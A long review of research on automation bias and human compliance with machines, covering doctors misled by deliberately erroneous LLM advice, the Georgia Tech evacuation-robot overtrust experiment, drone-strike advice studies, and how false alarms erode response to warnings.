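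Ordering people to check automated advice has not worked well. In a second gauge experiment, Skitka gave 144 students one of three kinds of training. In the ordinary training, students learned that they could verify the aid's directives. A second group learned that they must verify them, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong directives, students obeyed an average of 3.84 after the ordinary training, 3.31 after the order to verify and 2.59 after learning about the errors. Neither the order, nor adding the word "Verify" to every directive, nor having a second student as co-pilot made a statistically reliable difference.

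Learning about the errors helped, but students who did so still obeyed 43 per cent of the wrong directives and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. This may be because a directive reminds a trained person to check, and there is no reminder when the system is silent. The attention account may also explain why the order to verify had so little effect, since students who received it still had to keep steering.

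Accountability has a similarly mixed record. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. But conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, in which case an airline could not get the same result by announcing a new policy.

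### Doctors and wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

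Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The average score was 84.9 per cent in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent in the group with errors, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment (plausible range 8 to 20). The participating doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average.

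The trial cannot show how much the training helped, because every participant had received it. It does show that after 20 hours of training, doctors were still vulnerable to wrong recommendations, even when they were free to ignore them. The researchers planted the errors, so the result does not depend on how often ChatGPT makes mistakes. More accurate models would give doctors fewer wrong recommendations, but if Parasuraman and Manzey are right, doctors would also check the recommendations less.

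*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI recommendations made the participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether cues could help doctors recognize which AI recommendations to doubt. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from assessments by three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

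This result is more promising than that of the "Verify" label, perhaps because the traffic light helped doctors single out doubtful cases, whereas the label appeared with every directive, right or wrong. The traffic light was in effect a second opinion, and it would fail if all the models made the same mistake. The trial tested the traffic light and the benchmark figure together, so it is unclear whether the figure contributed anything.

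### When there is little time to check

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI model's estimate on the screen. For half of the images they had a ten-second countdown. The estimates on the screen came from a working model, which made substantial errors on about half of the images.

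To measure reliance, let *I* be the expert's initial estimate, *A* the AI's estimate and *F* the expert's final estimate. Reliance is then

|*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|).

Reliance is 0 if the expert ignores the AI's figure and 1 if the expert adopts it. An expert who first says 20 per cent, sees the AI's figure of 60 and settles on 40 scores 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant rise. Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less.

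Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement about whether the tumour share was above 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. This happened in 7 per cent of estimates, with or without the countdown. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Each average rests on only 19 cases, so the difference could be chance. The 7 per cent is a share of all estimates, including those for which the AI was right, so it is not comparable with the 65 per cent in the gauge experiment, which counted only wrong directives.

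The experts relied more on the AI under time pressure, and overall they were more accurate with it than without it. With the countdown running, their average error was 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with the AI. The error with the AI was also lower than the 13.6 points they averaged alone without a countdown. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone saw the same images a second time when the AI was available.

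Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure can improve decisions. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, earlier research by Rice and Keller found that operators with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found no such benefit when people screened X-rays of luggage with a high- or low-reliability aid. People and aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. The aid could reduce the harm from time pressure, but only if its advice came after the person had made an assessment. Urgent directives seldom allow this, because the message is often the first sign of danger.

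### Displayed confidence

A system that shows its confidence in its advice can help people decide when to check it. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people online to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from a model that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw its confidence in each prediction or its accuracy for similar individuals. Both kinds of information helped participants judge when to trust the model.

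The model was wrong in 8 of the 40 main cases. The researchers chose the cases so that the displayed figure was suitably low for four of these errors and misleadingly high for the other four, so the display gave participants no warning of half the errors. A high figure also gives people a reason not to check, and Behzad and colleagues cite research in which a model's stated confidence affected people's willingness to follow it. The participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, so they could discover that the figures were sometimes misleading, but an official who orders one evacuation in ten years gets no such practice.

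Language models can convey confidence through wording alone. *Augmentation or erosion* suggests that their fluent, assured prose may make automation bias more likely, but identifies no study that has tested this directly. Explanations from a system do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

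An operator's confidence is no better a guide. The pathology experts were more confident in their estimates when they had the AI's help, and those who were more confident with its help also relied on it more. But those who were more confident in the estimates they had made alone relied on it slightly less.

### When people reject good advice

People also reject algorithms that would have helped them. Behzad and colleagues describe algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and avoid algorithms, especially after seeing them make mistakes. Researchers have found resistance to algorithms in medicine, finance, hiring and even joke recommendations.

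Both tendencies can appear in one experiment. Rosbach and colleagues' experts moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's figure on average, further than the roughly 30 per cent that people typically move towards outside advice. Yet they seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own judgement. Only 67 of 560 estimates crossed the 25 per cent threshold, 29 for the better and 38 for the worse.

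People are more likely to discount a machine's advice when they have seen it err, have already formed a confident view and have time to defend it. They are more likely to follow it uncritically when other tasks compete for their attention, checking is difficult and its record so far looks good. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), another experiment with pathology experts, suggests that time pressure can shift people from the first pattern to the second. With plenty of time, the experts favoured AI advice close to their own estimates. Under time pressure, that preference weakened, their confidence fell and they relied more on the model.

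These conditions are tendencies, and the doctors in the 2025 trial were an exception. They had more than 12 minutes for each case, had been trained to criticise AI output and were completely free to ignore it, but the wrong advice still lowered their scores.

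## Whether people obey robots and AI systems in emergencies

A pilot who doubts an alert can check the gauges, but someone in a smoke-filled corridor may have only an exit sign and a machine pointing the way. In 2016, engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) reported an experiment in which a robot's directions conflicted with the exit signs. The robot had often just guided participants poorly.

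### The Georgia Tech evacuation experiment

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a study of 42 volunteers, most of them college students, who were not told its real purpose. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, then read a magazine article and filled in a survey. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which led some volunteers into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

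While the volunteer was reading behind a closed door, the team filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red LEDs and pointing its white arms toward an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had come in through, which was marked with exit signs, was in a different direction.

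*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and his colleagues, reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it guide badly a few minutes earlier. The other 16 volunteers were in small follow-up studies of different failures. For several of them, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. For six, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. According to the technology site Gizmodo, two of the six squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit.

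In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette gave a tally for all 42 volunteers. Subtracting the groups already described from that tally gives the figures for the remaining ten.

| Group | People | Followed the robot | Waited with it | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, robot had guided well | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Main experiment, robot had guided badly | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
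| Follow-up, robot pointed to the dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other follow-ups | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

These groups are so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the robot's earlier mistakes. A result of 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of about 75 per cent. The dark-room result is even less certain. Four of the six people did not leave by the safe route, but the true share could be anywhere from about 22 to 96 per cent. Wagner (2018), in *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon*, reports that 40 of the 42 followed or stood by the robot, while Robinette's tally is 39.

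### Why the volunteers may have followed

Following the robot was not obviously a mistake in the main experiment. The smoke was in the hallway through which the volunteers had entered, and the robot was pointing them to a real exit. Gizmodo reasonably suggests that they may have thought the robot was programmed to choose the best way out, which might not be the entrance if the fire was near it. The robot's sign identified it as emergency equipment and lit up when the alarm sounded. Volunteers who thought the robot was bad at finding meeting rooms could still assume it was connected to the building's fire system. If they did, they were wrong about the robot but not careless. The robot's instruction was plainly bad only in the dark room test, where most people hesitated or refused to follow it.

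The volunteers may also have followed the robot because they were in a study. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers considered whether the volunteers knew they were in no real danger, were being polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The team had told them it was testing whether the robot could guide people to a room, which gave them a reason to keep following it. The two people who waited beside the robot at the dark room also behaved much like participants expecting a researcher to come and tell them what to do next.

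Wagner, one of the engineers who ran the experiment, reports that some volunteers explained away the danger as part of the study, while others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. However, people followed the robot whether or not they said the emergency had seemed realistic, so disbelief cannot fully explain their compliance. Most also said they had noticed the robot's earlier mistake, so they did not comply because they had overlooked it.

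Wagner's own preferred candidate is narrowed attention. Many volunteers did not notice the exit sign and looked almost entirely at the robot. This matters for whether the word "overtrust" (trusting a system more than its performance warrants) fits what happened. In Wagner's framework, a situation calls for trust only if the person has two options, a risky one whose result depends on the robot and a safe one whose result does not. Let *G* be the value of following a robot that guides well, *B* the value of following one that guides badly, and *S* the value of leaving by one's own route. Trust is at stake when *G* > *S* > *B*. Someone who goes by the average result should then follow the robot if the chance that it will guide well is greater than

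(*S* − *B*) / (*G* − *B*).

Watching the robot circle the wrong room should lower that chance, but a volunteer who never saw the exit sign had no *S* to compare and so never decided to trust the robot. When the researchers asked afterwards, 81 per cent said that following the robot meant they had trusted it. Wagner thinks they inferred this from their own actions, much as the pilots in the engine-fire experiment "remembered" evidence that had not been there.

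### Why the same robot lost followers in simulations

The team was surprised because its earlier computer-based experiments had produced the opposite result. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited people online to find their way out of a virtual maze in two rounds. Before each round, participants chose whether to have a robot guide. A good robot went directly to the exit in about 30 seconds, while a bad one either took about 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

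In one version, with 106 participants, people earned a one-dollar bonus for escaping quickly. Of the 60 who had used a bad robot in the first round, 42 chose it again, compared with 25 of the 30 who had used a good one. In the other version, with 129 participants, the screen announced an emergency and a countdown, and people "survived" only if they got out within a minute. This time, 31 of the 60 people the robot had guided badly used it again, compared with 29 of the 30 it had guided well. In both versions, participants' reported trust fell by about half after a failure. When only a dollar was at stake, many used a robot they said they did not trust, out of curiosity or because they thought poor help was better than none.

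Simulated danger on a screen made people more discriminating, whereas smoke in a real corridor seems to have made them less so. The kind of mistake the robot made does not seem to explain the difference, even though the virtual robot had failed to escape from a maze and the real one had only failed to find a meeting room. Wagner also describes an office simulation, which the team later tried to recreate in the real building, where a robot got lost on the way to a meeting before an emergency began. The share of people who followed it still dropped sharply.

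A more likely reason is that people in the simulations were asked whether to trust the robot. Participants in the maze had just answered a survey about their trust in it, and then had to click to accept or refuse its help. They had also read that people with a bad guide typically did not survive and that about half of those without a guide did. In the corridor, nobody asked volunteers to make this choice. They opened a door and a robot was already pointing. If this explanation is right, asking people to choose, even briefly, may remind them of a machine's record, although no experiment in this series separated the effect of asking from the effect of the smoke.

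### Crowds, escorts and later experiments

Wagner's review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), reports another virtual experiment, which he ran with Mollik Nayyar. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, making mistakes on the way for some of them. An emergency then began, and the robot offered to guide the participant to an exit on the right. Some participants also saw a crowd running to the left. The robot either escorted the person all the way or directed them to a second robot further along.

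| What the participant had seen | Followed an escorting robot | Followed robots that passed people on |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and a crowd | under 12% | 3% |

The escorting robot lost twice as many followers when people saw others leaving in the opposite direction as it did when it made a mistake. This fits the long-standing finding that people take cues from those around them when deciding whether a warning is real. It also suggests a limit to the Georgia Tech result, since the robot guided those volunteers individually, according to Gizmodo. In a shopping mall where other shoppers were heading for the main doors, a robot pointing to the back might have had little success.

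The robot in the corridor stood still and pointed, so it most resembles those in the right-hand column, which at most 27 per cent of people followed. In the building, however, all 26 people followed it. The review acknowledges that physical experiments meant to confirm the simulations have had mixed results, and argues that simulations need support from tests with real robots. Results also vary between physical tests. In a mock evacuation that Boukas and colleagues ran in 2015, only about 12 per cent of evacuees followed the robot.

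The review nevertheless recommends that evacuation robots "be authoritative", with beacon lights, forceful gestures and a commanding manner, because so many people ignore alarms. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation. The recommendation is hard to reconcile with the 2016 findings, because a manner forceful enough to move reluctant office workers will also move them when the robot is wrong. The review's own first principle is that a robot must not mistakenly direct people towards danger. Robinette suggested at the time that a robot should tell people when not to trust it, but this requires the robot to detect its own error, which it could do with a jammed wheel but not with an out-of-date floor plan.

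Robots can also change what people do in an emergency without anyone obeying them. McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, asked 150 male university students and staff to play a gunman for five minutes in a virtual copy of Columbine High School. When two robots moved directly into the gunman's path with sirens, flashing lights and smoke, participants shot 46.6 per cent fewer victims than a comparison group without robots.

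The result concerns obstruction rather than authority, because the robots gave the gunman no orders. Lights and a siren made no significant difference until the robots also released smoke, which blocked his view. The comparison group came from an earlier study, so other differences between the two studies may have contributed. The participants were also playing a game in which the robots were a nuisance, and a real gunman may react differently.

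### Orders that carry no special knowledge

A robot tends to have less authority than a human in the same role when it tells people to do something dull or unpleasant and knows nothing they don't. McClurg summarises several such experiments. Cormier and colleagues had either a robot or a person run a session of tedious computer work, and participants protested significantly more to the robot, though people who protest may still comply. Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments that a robot administered, and might not accept that a robot had the authority to punish.

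Giving a robot more authority has had inconsistent effects on compliance. Sembroski and colleagues found more compliance with a robot that seemed to have greater authority than the experimenter, whereas Saunderson and Nejat found that people complied more with a robot that had no authority. In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, participants worked with a human and a robot and were influenced more by whichever had authority. So people can accept a robot's authority when the situation confers it, but a robot does not gain authority just by acting as if it were in charge.

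People also comply with machines that have no authority. In *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025), a researcher told each of 44 students that the experiment was over and left the room to arrange their course credit. A wheeled service table then rolled in, carrying a tablet with an invitation to answer 300 questions. Thirty-two students picked up the tablet, and students complied more with a 95-centimetre table than with a 132-centimetre one. Taller people are usually more persuasive than shorter ones, so designers cannot assume that human signs of authority will work for machines. However, the students were still in a robotics laboratory waiting for credit, and may have suspected that the experiment was not over.

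Wagner cites a case in which a robot waited outside a locked dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups did so about 70 per cent of the time, and individuals did so about 80 per cent of the time when the robot was disguised as a food-delivery robot. Fifteen people identified the robot as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them opened the door anyway. Wagner takes this as evidence that people will defer to robots they may not trust, but they could equally have opened the door out of ordinary courtesy, without much thought.

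### Advice from a machine that seems to know

Compliance is much higher when people are unsure of the facts and a machine appears to have them. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this with a simulated drone mission, in two experiments with 135 and 423 participants. Each of the 12 trials went as follows:

1. The participant saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one.
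2. One image came back without its symbol, and the participant said which it had carried.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed, at random.
4. The participant answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

The researchers had reminded participants that a mistake could kill children, and the robot had described itself as fallible. Its advice was worthless, but when it disagreed with participants, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second, and changed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 and 66.7 per cent. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from an initial 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment, and from 65.0 per cent to 41.3 per cent, worse than chance, in the second.

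The robot's appearance hardly mattered. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same figure on a screen, and a camera-equipped machine that displayed its verdict in a text box changed people's identifications nearly as often as a talking humanoid (65.1 per cent against 67.9). However, people who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their identifications more often, and in the second experiment participants on average rated it as better at the task than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, and not simply out of deference. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have called the robot intelligent to justify having followed it.

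Given that belief, switching was reasonable. A person who is right 72 per cent of the time does better by deferring to any adviser who is right more often and makes independent mistakes. People were also more likely to switch on the answers they felt least sure about. Their error was to assume the adviser was skilled without evidence, and they had no way to discover it because nobody told them whether their answers were right. An evacuee likewise can't check a robot's advice until they reach the exit or fail to. But the drone task was harder than reading an exit sign, participants could take as long as they liked, and none of them was in danger, so the percentages should not be applied to a fire.

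A medical example gives a similar rate. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people a video in which a household robot said that a character's medicine was due at four o'clock, while the character remembered five. Asked to put themselves in the character's place, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 the remembered one. In some versions, the robot explained where its information came from. This made no significant difference to which time viewers chose, but it changed what they blamed for the mismatch. Half of those who heard no explanation blamed the character's own error, while the most common answer among those who heard one was that somebody else had altered the robot's records. However, viewers were not relying on their own memory, and might have been less willing to accept the robot's time for their own prescriptions.

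Some people may follow a suggestion simply because it comes from an AI. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. Almost nobody chose person C without prompting, but 35 per cent did when told that an AI had named C. Several explained that artificial intelligence does not make mistakes. Most of those told about the AI's choice still chose somebody else.

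### Authority and presumed knowledge

These results conflict less than they appear to, because people can have two different reasons for doing what they are told. They may accept that the speaker is entitled to give orders, as an employee does with a manager. Or they may believe that the speaker knows something they don't, as when a traveller turns back because a stranger with no authority says the bridge is out.

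In the tedious computer work, the robot needed authority, because participants could see what the task was and whether it was worth doing, and the robot's order gave them no new information. In the drone task and the medicine video, it only needed to seem well informed. The corridor robot had some claim to both authority and knowledge, with its emergency sign and its apparent knowledge of a back exit. Georgia Tech Research Institute reports the researchers' guess that it had become an "authority figure" under time pressure, but participants' assumption that it knew a way out explains their behaviour at least as well.

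If people obey a machine because they think it knows the way, they should stop when something shows that it doesn't, whereas if they obey because of its status, evidence about the exits should matter little. The findings mostly favour the first explanation. In the virtual office, compliance fell from 75 to 45 per cent when a crowd ran the other way, which implied that other people knew something. In the Georgia Tech building, only an obvious error during the emergency turned people away from the robot. Its earlier mistakes had not, perhaps because they revealed little about whether it knew where the fire was.

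Urgent instructions from a machine are hard to refuse because they nearly always imply information that the recipient lacks, such as a sensor reading or a view of the next street. A machine with no social standing can therefore get people to act even if they would never take orders from it at work. A faulty machine can do the same as long as nothing nearby contradicts it.

### Real emergencies and current AI assistants

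None of these experiments put anyone in real danger, which ethics boards would not allow, and none tested whether people obey a current AI assistant in an emergency. A hidden person steered the Georgia Tech robot, the household robot followed a script, and the drone robot's advice was random. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, extended the physical tests to 112 people, alone and in groups, who did not know that a smoke alarm was coming. Their robot was also purpose-built for evacuation, and it offered to lead people to a distant and less familiar exit.

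A phone assistant differs from such a robot in ways that could raise or lower compliance. It cannot stand in a corridor and point, and in the virtual office, robots that escorted people did far better than those that only directed them. But its owner may have relied on it daily for years without seeing it fail at anything important. It can also answer questions. The 2021 review advises against this for evacuation robots because conversation slows people down, but someone who can ask "why not the front door?" may notice if the assistant has no good answer.

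The studies also provide little evidence about whether people follow instructions that are difficult or dangerous to carry out. Most people would walk to a different exit on weak evidence, since it takes only a minute, but leaving a child's school without the child or staying in a building that is filling with smoke is much harder. The closest test of a visibly bad instruction in these studies was when the robot directed six people towards a dark room, and only two of them went in.

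## How false alarms affect whether people obey the next alarm

Each volunteer in the robot experiments faced a single emergency, but someone who lives in a tornado-prone county or works beside an alarm panel hears many alarms over the years. Most of those alarms may be false even if the equipment is excellent.

### Why accurate detectors give mostly false alarms

Suppose that a sensor in a factory checks for a gas leak once a minute. It catches 99 per cent of real leaks, and when there is no leak it triggers in only one check out of 1,000. A real leak is present in one check out of 100,000. (These figures are invented.) Ten million checks will include 100 real leaks, of which the sensor catches 99. The remaining checks, nearly all of the ten million, produce about 10,000 false alarms. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, is therefore

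99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%.

Workers would hear about ten false alarms a week and a true one about every ten weeks. In general, if *s* is the share of real events that the detector catches, *f* the share of quiet checks in which it triggers anyway, and *b* the share of checks in which the event is real, the positive predictive value is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *s*. If the sensor caught every leak, its alarms would still be right only 1 per cent of the time, whereas with a hundredth as many false triggers they would be right half the time. Getty, Swets and colleagues point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value.

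Adding a second sensor helps much more than slightly improving the first. If the alarm sounds only when both sensors trigger, and their errors are independent, the 10,000 false alarms fall to about 10 and the positive predictive value rises to about 91 per cent, but the system misses one more leak in every hundred. Real sensors rarely do this well, because a cloud of steam that triggers one may also trigger the other.

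A manufacturer can truthfully advertise the factory sensor's false-trigger rate of 0.1 per cent, even though 99 per cent of the alarms workers experience are false. This share of alarms that are false is called the false-alarm ratio.

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, and about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes get a warning (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). *Cry Wolf Effect?* reports that a greater emphasis on avoiding false alarms has lowered the false alarm ratio since 2012. The share of tornadoes detected and the lead time have also fallen.

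### How likely a threat must be before an alert is worth sending

For the person who receives an alert, the choice depends on the cost of obeying wrongly and the loss from ignoring a real threat. A sender also has to consider what a false alarm does to the next alert. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *B* the benefit of a true alert, *C* the immediate cost of a false one, such as lost work and traffic accidents, and *T* its cost in lost future trust. On average, sending the alert gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)(*C* + *T*). The gain is larger when

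*p* > (*C* + *T*) / (*B* + *C* + *T*).

Suppose *B* is 50 and *C* is 10. If false alarms do no harm to trust, *T* is 0 and the sender should warn of any threat with a probability above 17 per cent. If *T* is 15, the threshold is 33 per cent. Two officials who disagree only about whether *T* is 0 or 15 would therefore disagree about whether to warn of a threat with a 25 per cent chance of being real.

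Failing to warn can also reduce trust. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) studied false alarms and missed tornadoes. According to Lim and colleagues' summary, both lowered trust in the National Weather Service and weakened people's intention to respond to future warnings. If the example also counts a loss of 15 in trust for each miss, the threshold falls from 33 to 28 per cent.

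Few designers have estimates of any of these quantities. Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, write that the only current guidance on the best threshold is the assumption that people weigh false alarms and misses equally. Equal weights would put the threshold at 50 per cent, so a town would get no warning about a dam with a 40 per cent chance of failing. The sender needs a better estimate of *T*, which depends on how people react to alarms that have been wrong before.

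### Following alarms and trusting silence

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, treated compliance with an alarm and reliance on its silence as two separate kinds of trust. In theory, compliance should depend only on how often alarms are true, and reliance only on how often silence is safe (the negative predictive value). If an alarm often sounds falsely but never misses a danger, its user should check whether each alarm is true but not watch for danger between alarms.

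People do not fully separate compliance from reliance. Dixon and Wickens had pilots fly a simulated drone, search for targets and watch four gauges with the help of an alarm. More misses reduced only reliance, while more false alarms appeared to reduce both. The evidence for the effect of false alarms was statistically weak, so Dixon, Wickens and McCarley designed a more sensitive test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006).

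Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

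When an alarm was true, students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect alarm. They still responded to 93 per cent of true alarms, but they checked the gauge first, which is a small-scale version of the milling that follows a public warning. Misses did not slow responses in the same way, as students whose alarm missed most failures responded in 0.37 seconds when it sounded.

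False alarms also made students worse at the joystick task before any alarm had sounded. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they should have ignored the gauge during this time, but they seem to have kept looking at it. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for students whose alarm missed failures and no more than 131 for the other two groups. The difference between the two groups with faulty alarms could be due to chance. But students who got false alarms detected failures less accurately than students with no alarm, so an alarm with enough false alarms can be worse than none.

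One possible explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested this by making both errors equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red "threat" or green "no threat" cue, and learned after every trial whether they had been right. The reliability of the green cue did not affect how much students followed the red one. But when only 75 per cent of red cues were correct, students gave the green cue no weight, although it was right 90 per cent of the time, whereas they relied on it when 95 per cent of red cues were correct.

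Visibility alone therefore cannot explain the pattern. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them more watchful. Compliance also seems harder to reduce than reliance. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey, which Wiczorek and colleagues cite, a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger increase in false alarms.

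How much compliance falls may depend on how often the alarm is right. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90 per cent of people responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true. The other 10 per cent or so responded either to every alarm or to none.

Probability matching, which means responding to alarms only as often as they are true, is a poor strategy even when missing a true alarm is no worse than responding to a false one. If 75 per cent of alarms are true, a person who always responds is right 75 per cent of the time. A person who responds to a random 75 per cent is right only 62.5 per cent of the time, because they respond to some false alarms and ignore some true ones. The strategy is much worse in an emergency. If only 1 per cent of gas alarms were true, factory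 workers who matched that rate would respond to one real leak in a hundred. People outside the laboratory can often do better than respond at random, because they can look or sniff for other signs of danger.

### Evidence for and against a cry-wolf effect

Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable. Researchers usually trace the idea to Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984). Experiments with alarms have supported it for decades, but research on public warnings is more divided.

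LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, studied responses to weather warnings in a laboratory experiment, which LeClerc (2014) describes in full in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company on 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of play money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20 per cent. Each night a computer advised them whether to salt. The chance of freezing that triggered a recommendation to salt varied by group, so the number of false alarms did too.

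| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes it missed (of 18) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means the advice had no influence, because students' choices matched it only as often as they would have without it. Compliance was lowest at the top and bottom of the table. The drop at the top looks like a cry-wolf effect, and the drop at the bottom suggests that advice also loses its influence when it misses most freezes. In the middle, raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent made no significant difference to compliance, trust or the quality of decisions.

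The effect was modest. LeClerc and Joslyn call false alarms a "subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed warnings, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Even this may overstate the loss of trust, because advice to salt at a 10 per cent chance of freezing was bad advice, and students who ignored it on mild nights saved money. But the false-alarm ratio varied only between 53 and 68 per cent, so the experiment cannot show what happens when it rises from 10 per cent to 90.

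Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 onwards. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios, after adjusting for tornado frequency, tornado strength and warning lead time. Casualties are an indirect measure of whether people obeyed the warnings, and areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, such as how easily residents can reach a shelter.

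For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 residents of 17 areas within a month of a tornado warning or a tornado there and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio, the odds of doing so fell by about 18 per cent, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing fell by about 39 per cent.

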